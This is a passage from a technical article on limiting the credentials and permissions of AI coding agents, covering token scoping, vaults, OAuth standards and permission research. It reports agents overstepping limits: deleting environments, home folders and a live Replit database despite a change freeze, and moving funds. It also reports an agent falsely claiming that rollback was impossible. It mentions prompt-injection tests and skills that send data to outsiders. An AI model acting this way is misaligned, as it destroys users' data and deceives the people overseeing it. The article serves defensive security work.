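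The losses add up to $500,000, and the forgotten token accounts for 96% of them. That token can account for most of the expected loss even if the agent, which doesn't need it for its work, is much less likely to misuse it. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of misusing each of the four working credentials, and only a 0.5% chance of misusing the forgotten one. The expected yearly loss is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 for the four together and 0.005 × $480,000 = $2,400 for the forgotten token, which is 71% of the total.

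All of these figures are guesses, but the ranking would hold even if they were far off. The worst case for the forgotten token would still exceed that of the other four combined unless the company had overestimated the loss of its database at least 24-fold. Revoking the token is also the easiest remedy, since nothing uses it and no one's work would be interrupted.

### Why agents start with too much

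An agent, like any program, normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, or as Docker puts it, "runs as you". If a developer set up a cloud login six months ago and forgot about it, every agent started from that account since then has been able to use it. The agent has no identity of its own that the company could give narrower permissions.

This was easier to accept with ordinary software, because somebody could work out beforehand what a program needed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers list the necessary permissions before anyone installs them. A user gives an agent its task in a sentence and can change it with the next. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, and then to summarise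 the same issue. The agent needs permission to write in one comment box for the first request, but only permission to read for the second. People probably give agents all of the user's access in large part because it saves working out the permissions for each request.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls the general problem excessive agency and includes it in its 2025 list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models. It names three causes: tools with functions the task doesn't need, permissions that are too wide, and freedom to take consequential steps without approval. According to Kenney and colleagues' summary, OWASP advises developers to put privileged functions in ordinary code instead of showing the model a token, run tools with the individual user's permissions, and grant the smallest scope that works.

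The second piece of advice caps an agent's access, which helps when the agent would otherwise use a shared administrator account. It helps much less when the agent's user is an administrator.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's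 approval normally required for such changes.

Amazon replied on its website the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It added that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

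TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its reply the report's central claim, that Kiro had deleted the environment. The company did deny the report's claim that a second outage involving its tool Amazon Q Developer had affected AWS.

Amazon has a good case about the access settings. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro, just as it would have stopped an engineer or a faulty script. An inventory of existing access is meant to find such "broader permissions than expected".

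The role made the deletion possible, but if the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion as the repair. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, which is hard to assess without error figures for work done with and without them. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but nobody has published whether that setting was on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the setting was off or that someone approved the steps without much thought.

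AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error, but a company might well add a reviewer after a purely human mistake, so the change is weak evidence about the cause. Both accounts agree that one engineer's session could change a live service so drastically, and peer review does address that weakness.

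In a later part of its series, Docker quotes the exact request that the engineer supposedly typed and describes Kiro's reasoning, without naming a source for either. It also presents the outage as the first of several, including failures of Amazon's online shop in March 2026, which it attributes to AI-written code. But according to Fortune (2026), Amazon wrote that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

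### Patterns in the collected incidents

Kiro and PocketOS are two of many cases. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the result by hand. They count 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

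The largest group, with 65 incidents, is deleted data and destroyed code. Another 59 involve poor access control, agents that got around a restriction, or agents that took on a developer's higher privileges to finish a task. The rest are service disruptions (30), false or silently corrupted records (23), leaks (22) and financial losses (19). Halamish and Tokarev blame most of the deletions on coding agents that worked without a confirmation step.

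Docker's collection is much smaller, with at least ten incidents across six coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, but it shows the effect of inherited permissions more clearly. In one incident, a user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old code folder. The agent ran a command to delete three project items and the user's entire home folder. The account had permission to delete all of it, and the user could not recover the files.

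Both publishers sell protection against the kind of incidents they describe. Docker recommends its own Sandboxes product throughout the series. Halamish and Tokarev wrote for the data security company Cyera, which has since launched a product, Agent Guardian. Cyera promotes it with articles about such incidents, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). That doesn't make the incidents untrue, but it gives both companies a reason to look for cases their products would have prevented.

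The Cyera study's numbers need care for other reasons too. Its groups add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may be in two groups, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had restored it a month before they wrote this.

Neither collection can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without an incident or how many incidents stayed private. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. More people were using coding agents by then, and more were probably reporting what went wrong, so the risk per session may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The collections do show that the combination at PocketOS, a broad credential and no check before a destructive request, has occurred in many places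 and with several products.

### Revoking, moving and hiding credentials

Credentials that nobody needs should be removed first. Somebody has to revoke each one at the service that issued it, because deleting the file that holds it may leave copies in backups, old versions of the code or the record of past commands. They should first check when the credential was last used, in case a forgotten job depends on it.

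If the developer needs a credential and the agent doesn't, it can stay on the computer as long as the agent can't read it. One way to prevent the agent from reading it is to run the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) that contains only the project folder. Docker's Sandboxes work this way. The project folder still needs to be checked for credentials, since `.env` files are usually in it.

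That leaves the credentials the agent's work depends on. For these, a company can use vault-mediated execution, in which the agent names a connection and a trusted component adds the credential where the model can't see it. In the version that Kenney and colleagues describe, a request goes through these steps:

1. An administrator stores the credential in the vault as a connector, along with the address of the service it belongs to. The agent receives only the connector's identifier.
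2. The model writes code that calls the service through that connector. The code contains no credential.
3. The request leaves the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for running its code, through a component that the agent doesn't control. This component compares the destination with the connector's stored address.
4. If the two match, the component adds the credential to the request. A request to any other address goes out without it.
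5. The service checks the credential as usual, carries out the operation and sends its reply to the agent.

The model can't repeat a secret it has never received, and anyone who searches the agent's machine will find no credentials to steal. Docker's product follows the same principle by forcing all the agent's internet traffic through a proxy, a program on the developer's own computer.

### The September 2026 test of a vault

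Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, a public database of economic statistics. They specified the expected result of each probe before running it.

The probes checked the places where an agent might find the credential. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The code prepared a request to GitHub without a credential, yet GitHub accepted it and returned the details of a logged-in user, so the vault must have added the credential later.

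That success matters because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing. The team then sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API, for which the agent had no connector, rejected a request as unauthenticated. The network addresses from which cloud servers fetch their own credentials did not respond. All 16 probes had the expected result.

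The FRED connector didn't work, however. FRED requires its key in the web address of the request, but somebody had set up the vault to send it in a header, a separate field, so the service rejected the request. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so the study could report a perfect security score despite the broken connector. After a failure like this in daily use, a developer in a hurry may paste the key into the chat, which would expose it.

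Kenney and colleagues ran sixteen probes on their own vault to check that the design works, and they claim little more than that. They did not test redirects, in which a service sends a request on to another address, or a service that an attacker had taken over. They also made only harmless, read-only requests, so the study does not show whether the vault would refuse a destructive one.

### Logging in through a browser

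A short-lived login also avoids storing a permanent token in a file. The user approves access on a web page, as with Railway's MCP server, and the service issues a token that soon expires. The usual standard is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password.

Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, while a vault makes a token harder to steal. With a browser login, some program on the user's side still has to hold the token, and the agent may be able to read it there. Many command-line tools also save a second, longer-lived token to disk so that they can renew the first without asking the user to log in again. Where browser logins are used, the inventory should include a search for these files.

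A browser login ties access to a named person who has just approved it, and it suits work done while that person is present. A vault is more practical for jobs that run overnight, when nobody is there to approve a login. A company can also combine the two by storing the token from a browser login in the vault. Corvic's vault has a connector type for OAuth, but the experiments didn't cover renewing these tokens.

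### Harmful requests through a permitted connection

Hiding the credential doesn't change what it permits. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because if the stored token can delete, the vault will add it to a deletion request just as it would to any other request for the same address.

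At PocketOS, a vault would have helped if the agent's session had included only a connector for staging, because the agent would then have had no way to use the token from the old file. If the session had included a connector holding that same token, the vault would have attached it to the `volumeDelete` call, which would have deleted the database just as quickly.

In one case from Halamish and Tokarev's collection, a user of a cryptocurrency exchange asked Claude Code to close a single trading position. The user reported that the agent also moved nearly all of the available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the US dollar), into another of the user's wallets. The exchange accepted the transfer because the user's credentials allowed it, and it would also have accepted it if the credentials had come from a vault.

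Docker's example for Cost Explorer combines a hidden key with a list of permitted internet addresses. The list blocks services the agent shouldn't call, but it can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones sent to the same address. In the example, the key is read-only, and an engineer has to set that restriction at AWS when creating the key.

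## Issuing tokens that fit the task

The service that accepts a credential enforces the limits on it, and many services can already enforce quite narrow permissions. Choosing the right permissions for each task is harder, and most recent research is about that choice.

### Six limits on a token

An issuer can limit a token in six ways:

- By operation: the bearer may add a domain but not delete a volume.
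- By resource: the bearer may change one project and no other.
- By environment: the token works in staging but not in production.
- By lifetime: the token stops working after a set time.
- By receiving service: only the named service accepts the token. The standards call that service the token's audience.
- By caller: the service accepts the token only from a program that proves it holds a particular secret key.

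A short token lifetime does little to prevent a mistake in the middle of a task, since the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. But it does help with tokens left over from earlier work. Crane had made the PocketOS token for an earlier job, and if it had expired after half an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it in the file.

A token's lifetime also matters because a service that checks only the signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer, will accept a revoked token until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes several solutions. The issuer can notify services of each revocation, publish a compact record that services use to check whether a token is still valid, or make every token expire after about five minutes and have agents renew it. Renewal is the simplest, but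 it requires some program to hold a longer-lived credential.

### The intersection rule

Permissions usually come from several people. An administrator sets up the developer's account, the company decides what its agents may do in general, and the developer starts a particular task. The agent should be able to do only what all of them allow, minus anything the company has ruled out explicitly:

E = (U ∩ R ∩ T) \ D

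Here U is the set of things the user may do, R is the ceiling for the agent's role, T is the grant for the task, and D is the set of prohibitions. The effective authority, E, is what remains. An agent started by an administrator doesn't get all of the administrator's permissions, because R and T still apply. If nobody sets R or T, the agent gets everything in U, which is how most coding agents run today.

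Under this rule, a narrower list can make up for one that is too wide, but if any list omits a permission the agent needs, the agent does not get it, whatever the other lists contain. Adding lists therefore makes the system safer but causes more tasks to fail. If each of three lists omits a needed permission in 5% of tasks, independently of the others, about 14% of tasks (1 − 0.95³) will fail.

The rule must also hold after the token is issued. If the developer loses access to a project at noon, a token issued at 11:50 may keep working until it expires, unless the service checks the developer's current permissions on each request.

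### A token for changing web addresses in staging

The sailing-club company from the inventory has revoked its forgotten hosting token and now wants an agent to test some new web addresses. The developer may do anything in both environments, but the company's ceiling for agents allows only domain changes and releases in staging. The grant for this task lets the agent add and remove the booking site's staging domains for 30 minutes, except for the address that every team's automatic tests use, which a prohibition protects.

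The hosting provider is hypothetical too, since this takes finer permissions than Railway's ordinary tokens offer. Here are five other things the agent might try with the token:

| Request | Limit that stops it | Likely result without that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the staging storage volume | Operation | The team has to rebuild the staging database |
| Remove a domain from the live booking site | Environment | Sailing clubs can't reach the site |
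| Add a public domain to the accounts system in staging | Resource | Strangers can open an unfinished system |
| Create another token | Operation | The agent gets a token without these limits |
| Add a staging domain after 31 minutes | Lifetime | A forgotten copy still works months later |

Token creation is easy to overlook. A token that can create other tokens is only as narrow as the widest token it can create.

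The other two limits restrict which service accepts the token and who can use it. If the agent sends this token to the company's email service by mistake, that service rejects it because the token names a different audience. If someone copies the token to another computer and tries to use it, the hosting provider rejects it because the secret key wasn't copied with it.

The provider must use its own records to enforce the environment limit. A request to remove a domain may contain only an identifier, as the deletion request at PocketOS did, and the agent may be wrong about which environment that identifier belongs to. The server must look up the domain's environment and compare it with the token's. If the server instead relies on an environment named in the request, an agent that is wrong about the domain's environment can name the wrong one and pass the check.

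### What existing mechanisms can express

In OAuth, the standard behind many browser logins, "scope" has a narrower meaning than security engineers generally give it. RFC 6749, a 2012 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, defines a scope as a list of words separated by spaces, and each service decides what its words mean. GitHub, for example, uses `repo` for reading and changing code and `delete_repo` for deleting a whole repository. These words can separate editing from deleting, but `repo` covers every repository the user can reach. A service could define a word for each combination of operation, project and environment, but 20 operations on 50 projects in three environments would take 3,000 words.

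RFC 9396, on rich authorization requests, replaces the words with structured data. The domain token might be requested like this:

```json
{
  "type": "hosting_domains",
  "actions": ["add", "remove"],
  "locations": ["https://api.host.example"],
  "identifier": "booking-site",
  "environment": "staging"
}
```

The standard defines common fields such as `actions` and `locations`, and a service can add its own, as the invented host does here with `environment`. A request can also specify an amount of money or a single file. But each service has to define what its types mean and write the code that enforces them. If a service has only one internal permission for all changes to a project, a more detailed request can't limit a token to some of those changes.

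Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program present one token and request another, such as one with a smaller scope or a different audience. A vault could use it to keep a broad token and give out narrow ones. The new token can also name both the user and the agent acting for that user, so the service can distinguish an agent's requests from a person's in its logs. However, the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower; that depends on the issuer's policy. Revoking the old token also doesn't necessarily revoke the new one.

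*AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for agents that pass work to other agents, does impose such a requirement. Each token covers one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A token derived from it must cover the same action and resource, may not last longer or allow more calls, and must permit fewer further handovers. Because this rule compares each derived token with its parent separately, two derived tokens could together allow twice as many calls as the parent, unless the system also deducts their calls from the parent's allowance.

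RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 are the two main standards for sender-constrained tokens, which are bound to a particular caller. Under RFC 9449, the program creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the program uses the secret key to sign a short statement containing the request's address, method and time. A thief who copies only the token can't produce that signature. The binding doesn't limit what the token can be used for, and it fails if the agent can also read the secret key. If Crane's file had contained that key along with the token, the agent could still have used the token.

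Amazon's cloud applies the intersection rule. A program that takes on a role can attach a session policy, a list of permissions for that session alone. The session then gets only what both the role's policy and the session policy allow, although a policy on the resource itself can add permissions if it names that session. An explicit prohibition overrides any permission. A session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, so the 30-minute task fits. These policies can name operations and resources in detail and set conditions such as the caller's network address, but they can't limit the number of operations, for example by allowing five deletions and refusing the sixth.

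Databases have their own permissions, called grants. In Postgres, an administrator can separately let an account read a table, add rows, change rows or delete rows, and can limit access to particular columns or rows. An agent that writes reports needs only permission to read. An agent with permission to change rows can blank out every value in a table, even if it can't delete rows. An administrator can't separately grant the right to remove a whole table, because that right belongs to the table's owner. Programs that change a database's structure often connect as the owner, so an agent that uses the same login to add a column can also remove the table. Grants don't expire by themselves. An administrator can set an expiry date for a password in Postgres, but that doesn't end a session that is already open.

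### Railway's four levels of access

A company can have all this machinery available and still end up with an account-wide token. Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate to Railway's API, from broadest to narrowest:

| Level | What it reaches | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all the user's workspaces | None |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None |
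| Project token | One project, or one environment of it | None |
| OAuth login for an outside application | What the user agrees to | Permissions the user grants |

He recommends workspace tokens for a team's build and release system, and describes the OAuth level as a way for applications to offer "Login with Railway". Neither suits a developer who wants to change a domain from the command line. The project token comes closest, but it doesn't restrict which operations are allowed.

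The person creating a token also has little reason to choose a narrow one, because missing permissions cause an error at once, while excess permissions cause no trouble until something goes wrong. If the widest token is the easiest to create, as it was on Railway, most people will use it.

A provider can preselect the narrowest access level, set an expiry date unless the user removes it, and list what the token will be able to delete before creating it. When a program requests a token without naming a scope, RFC 6749 lets the service either apply a default scope or refuse the request. Refusing takes more of the developer's time, but it means someone has to choose the scope.

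Railway also lets administrators turn off certain actions for everyone else in a workspace, which corresponds to the prohibitions in the intersection rule. When Abdelwahab wrote in April, administrators could turn off only two actions, both ways of making a service reachable from the internet, so they could not block volume deletion with this setting.

### Standards work on agent identity

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on existing standards, including OAuth, which MCP already uses as its main way of authorising agents. It covers agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted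 sources. Most of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft of recommended practices by engineers from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. It calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they work for anyone who has them, don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The draft requires every agent credential to have an expiry time and forbids giving the model access to any credential. A second draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), combines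 several OAuth extensions so that a service can check what the user consented to and trace authority passed through several agents.

Both are drafts by individuals, which the IETF hasn't adopted as standards. They also leave the NIST paper's question unanswered. Kasselman and colleagues expect somebody to translate the agent's task into permissions before it requests a token, but they place that translation outside the draft's scope, so a secure token can still carry the wrong permissions.

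### Measuring a task classifier

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (September 2026) tested one way to automate the translation. The evaluation uses 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, out of 15 that include reading a database and sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed with these almost perfectly.

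In this design, the agent gets a permission only if the department's ceiling includes it, a classifier predicts from the task's text that the agent needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the other permissions granted. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes. It gives each permission a confidence score, which must reach 0.8 for a high-risk permission and 0.4 for a low-risk one.

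Noyan scored each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. On the 100 tasks held back for testing, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of that exposure, and the classifier alone removed 84.2%. Together they removed 84.4%, so the ceilings added only 0.2 percentage points to what the classifier achieved.

These percentages use a generous baseline, since few companies give every agent every permission. Compared with agents that already have a department ceiling, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure. Used alone, it left about 4.9 points of exposure per task, of which only about 0.5 came from permissions the task didn't need.

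At the setting Noyan recommends, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and the combined system did so in 23%. The exposure figure counts those wrongly withheld permissions as a success. The ceilings' extra 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks in which they removed a necessary permission.

Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% runs from about 14% to 30%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why it missed the 10% limit. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan gave six examples instead of training, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks at one setting, but its precision there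 was 0.84. The most promising change was to use a fixed list instead of the trained classifier to control permission to send email outside the company. That raised precision to 0.94 and lowered the share of tasks short of a permission to 18%.

The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect while the trained classifier was in use, because the classifier never granted one. Noyan then removed the classifier and applied the rules directly to the department ceilings. The rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one half of a forbidden pair, which the agent lost because its department had both. A check during the task that acts only when an agent tries to use the second half should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan hasn't built one.

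These results come from one independent researcher's test on a synthetic company, and the classifier was trained on the same six departments it was tested on. The evaluation used only harmless tasks and doesn't measure how often someone could gain extra permissions by altering the task text that the classifier reads. Task grants probably give fewer permissions than department ceilings, because a ceiling has to cover everything the department ever does, but the exact percentages would differ at another company.

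### When one permission covers two very different actions

A better classifier would have fixed little of the remaining error. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess because it covers both a harmless price list and customers' personal details. Noyan concludes that dividing the permissions more finely would now help more than improving the classifier that chooses among them.

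Separating permission to edit from permission to delete matters most for production systems, but this separation is often missing. Even where it exists, editing can destroy data. In Amazon's file storage, permission to write a file includes permission to overwrite an existing one, and the old contents are lost unless the customer has turned on versioning. Whoever defines the permissions has to check what each operation can destroy, because its name may not make that clear.

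A customer whose provider offers only broad tokens can build a partial substitute for narrow ones. A small program on a separate machine holds the broad token and accepts only two requests from the agent, "add a domain" and "remove a domain", with the project and environment already fixed. A database can do the same with a stored function that runs with its owner's rights and performs one operation. This works as long as the agent can't get the broad token another way, but somebody has to maintain the program.

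### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An hour-long task may need a particular permission for only two minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws permissions during the task. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program starts with access to the main file it has to edit and that file's tests. The change also affects a second file. When the agent requests access to it, PORTICO checks that a contract written for the task allows this, then issues a temporary handle, which works like a token for that file. The handle stops working once the tests pass. The agent then needs a new grant to open the file, even if the file's name is still in its context.

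The agent can't extend or end a grant just by claiming it has finished. PORTICO relies on events it can observe, such as the result of a test it ran itself.

In ten runs, an agent tried to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them allowed all ten. Like Leong's sandbox trials, these runs show that the code works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how often agents attempt such reuse in ordinary work.

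Agents also complete fewer tasks when permissions are withdrawn. In a set of coding jobs that often needed access to a second file, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 under a fixed list of permissions. On real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases under PORTICO and in all 42 when the system never withdrew permissions. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again. A 30-minute token is cruder, but its owner doesn't have to specify when each part of a task is over.

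The results cover files, code repositories and network requests. Databases and cloud services remain untested. A permission can also expire after an agent sends a request but before the service carries it out, so the service has to check the permission again immediately before acting.

### Who writes the rules

Santos-Grueiro found that PORTICO grants a permission even when its contract includes it by mistake. This is a general weakness in the field. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. One of the reviewed studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0–98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted operations is safer because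 anything its author forgot is refused, which prompts someone to correct the list.

People can write good lists of permitted actions for repeated work, such as a nightly report, but not for every request a user might type. Progent, a system from Berkeley and two other universities, uses a language model to write the rules for each task. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that user.

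Ordinary code then compares each new set of rules with the old one using a solver, a program that can prove whether the old rules already allowed every tool call that the new ones allow. If they did, the change takes effect; otherwise it needs approval. A hostile message that caused the model to add a rule allowing email to a stranger would therefore trigger an approval request. In one of the two benchmarks, only 6% of changes needed approval.

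Shi and colleagues tested Progent by planting hostile instructions in the data that agents read. Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. In these tests, every widening of the rules was approved automatically, to represent a careless user, so the reduction came from the rules the model wrote and not from the approval step. The initial rules alone, which the model wrote before it saw any hostile text, cut the 39.9% rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every widening, the rate was zero.

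The solver can prove that permissions haven't grown, but not that they were right to begin with, so it would accept an initial set that includes volume deletion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of Progent, warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that hostile text could lead the update step to relax them. The solver and the approval step address the second risk, provided that whoever approves broader permissions reads them first.

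Classifiers such as Noyan's are a middle option between these approaches. They can select only predefined permissions that match real credentials, so they can't create new rules, and their behaviour stays the same until they are retrained. But they can't express a restriction such as "post only to this person", which a generated rule can.

A skill is a reusable package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for skills that lead an agent to do more than the user's task requires. One example is a skill that tracks work sessions. When a user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill also leads the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history. Another user might want a report sent somewhere, so nobody can classify the action as excessive without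 knowing the task.

SkillScope generates tasks that suit a skill and runs them with and without each suspect action. An action counts as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (nearly 10%) had at least one excessive action. Wu and colleagues then rewrote skills so that these actions run only when the task calls for them. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still worked. The definition could be too broad for live operations, because it would count a backup made before a database change as excessive if the change succeeds without it.

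The three results can't be ranked because Noyan measured permissions withheld, Shi and colleagues measured successful attacks, and Wu and colleagues measured actions taken. None of them measured how often a limit stops an overeager agent when no attacker is involved. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addressed this problem, which is the one PocketOS had.

In production, it is sensible for people to write the ceiling and the prohibitions, which change rarely and deserve a review, and for a model or classifier to choose permissions within them. A mistake in that choice can then expose only what the ceiling allows. If the ceiling for agents excludes deleting volumes, no agent's token can permit it, whatever the task description says.

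### Users who widen the permissions

If thirty developers each start five tasks a day and 21% of the tasks lack a permission, refusals will cause about 31 interruptions a day. The developers will soon look for a way to avoid these interruptions, and the quickest is a broader token. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports about agents' misuse of files, which found that users routinely have to choose between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval. Shi and colleagues also name mistaken approvals as a limit of their system.

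How much protection remains depends on how long the wider permission lasts. Noyan's combined system withheld something in 23% of tasks. If the user switches to the full department ceiling for those tasks only, the average reduction in exposure falls from 84.4% to about 71%, which keeps most of the benefit. If the user switches permanently after the first few failures, the reduction falls to 27.9%, and the company is left with ordinary role-based access.

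Granting a narrow permission has to be quicker than granting a broad one. When a service refuses an agent's request, the harness can offer the user a grant that covers only that operation on that resource and expires when the task ends. The company can record these grants and add the common ones to the standard permissions for that kind of work, so that agents aren't repeatedly refused the same request. The harness should not offer grants to delete production data, however often an agent asks for them.

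## Separating development from production

Narrowly scoped tokens work only if someone chooses the right permissions. When an agent works on a copy of the system and has no path to the live one, a mistake in those permissions can damage only the copy.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a website where an AI agent writes and runs the software that users describe. The app was for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that Lemkin founded. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

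Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent was in a development session that used the same database as the published app, so a command that cleared the test data also cleared the live data. SaaStr admits that nobody there had thought development and production could share a database.

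The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Fortune reported that month that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", while the summary quoted in Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* says the rollback worked. Both can be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may just have produced a plausible answer with nothing to base it on.

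Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is an enforced freeze. The separate databases matter more, because with them an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only test data.

### What Replit separates now

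Replit's documentation now describes two databases for every app, one for development and one for production. The app's code gets its database address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the agent's session and another in the published app. The agent can change only the development database. For most apps, it can also read live data through a read replica, a read-only copy that keeps receiving changes from the production database.

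The agent's changes can now reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then compares the structure of the two databases and applies the agent's changes, such as added or removed columns and tables, to production. An ordinary program called drizzle-kit works out the differences, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval.

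Comparing database structures cannot show what the agent meant to do. If the agent renames a column from `phone` to `mobile`, the comparison shows one column missing and another added, just as it would if the agent had deleted one column and added an unrelated one. Replit therefore asks the user about renames, and its documentation warns that production loses the data if the user doesn't confirm. An agent with no access to production can still cause data loss there if its user clicks through the questions without reading them.

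The app's code gives the agent a wider path to production data, because the agent writes this code and it runs with the production password after publication. A faulty clean-up routine might delete ten test orders in development, then every real order once the app is published a day later. Separate databases give people time to find such a fault before publication, but someone still has to check the code for it.

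Older apps kept a shared database for much longer. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both all used one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion. Users can also add their own database address, so Replit recommends checking which server each environment connects to. The `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` setting is not a reliable check, because it describes Replit's own platform rather than the user's app and can read "production" in a development session.

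### The layers that have to hold

A company that runs its own systems has more to separate than a database. Anything that development and production share is a possible path between them:

| Layer | What a shared one lets through |
|---|---|
| Cloud account or project | A token or clean-up command for the whole account reaches the live system |
| Credentials | A login meant for tests also opens production |
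| Network | A program in the test system can connect to live servers, and any production password it finds will work there |
| Data | A test deletion removes real records, and a test message goes to real customers |
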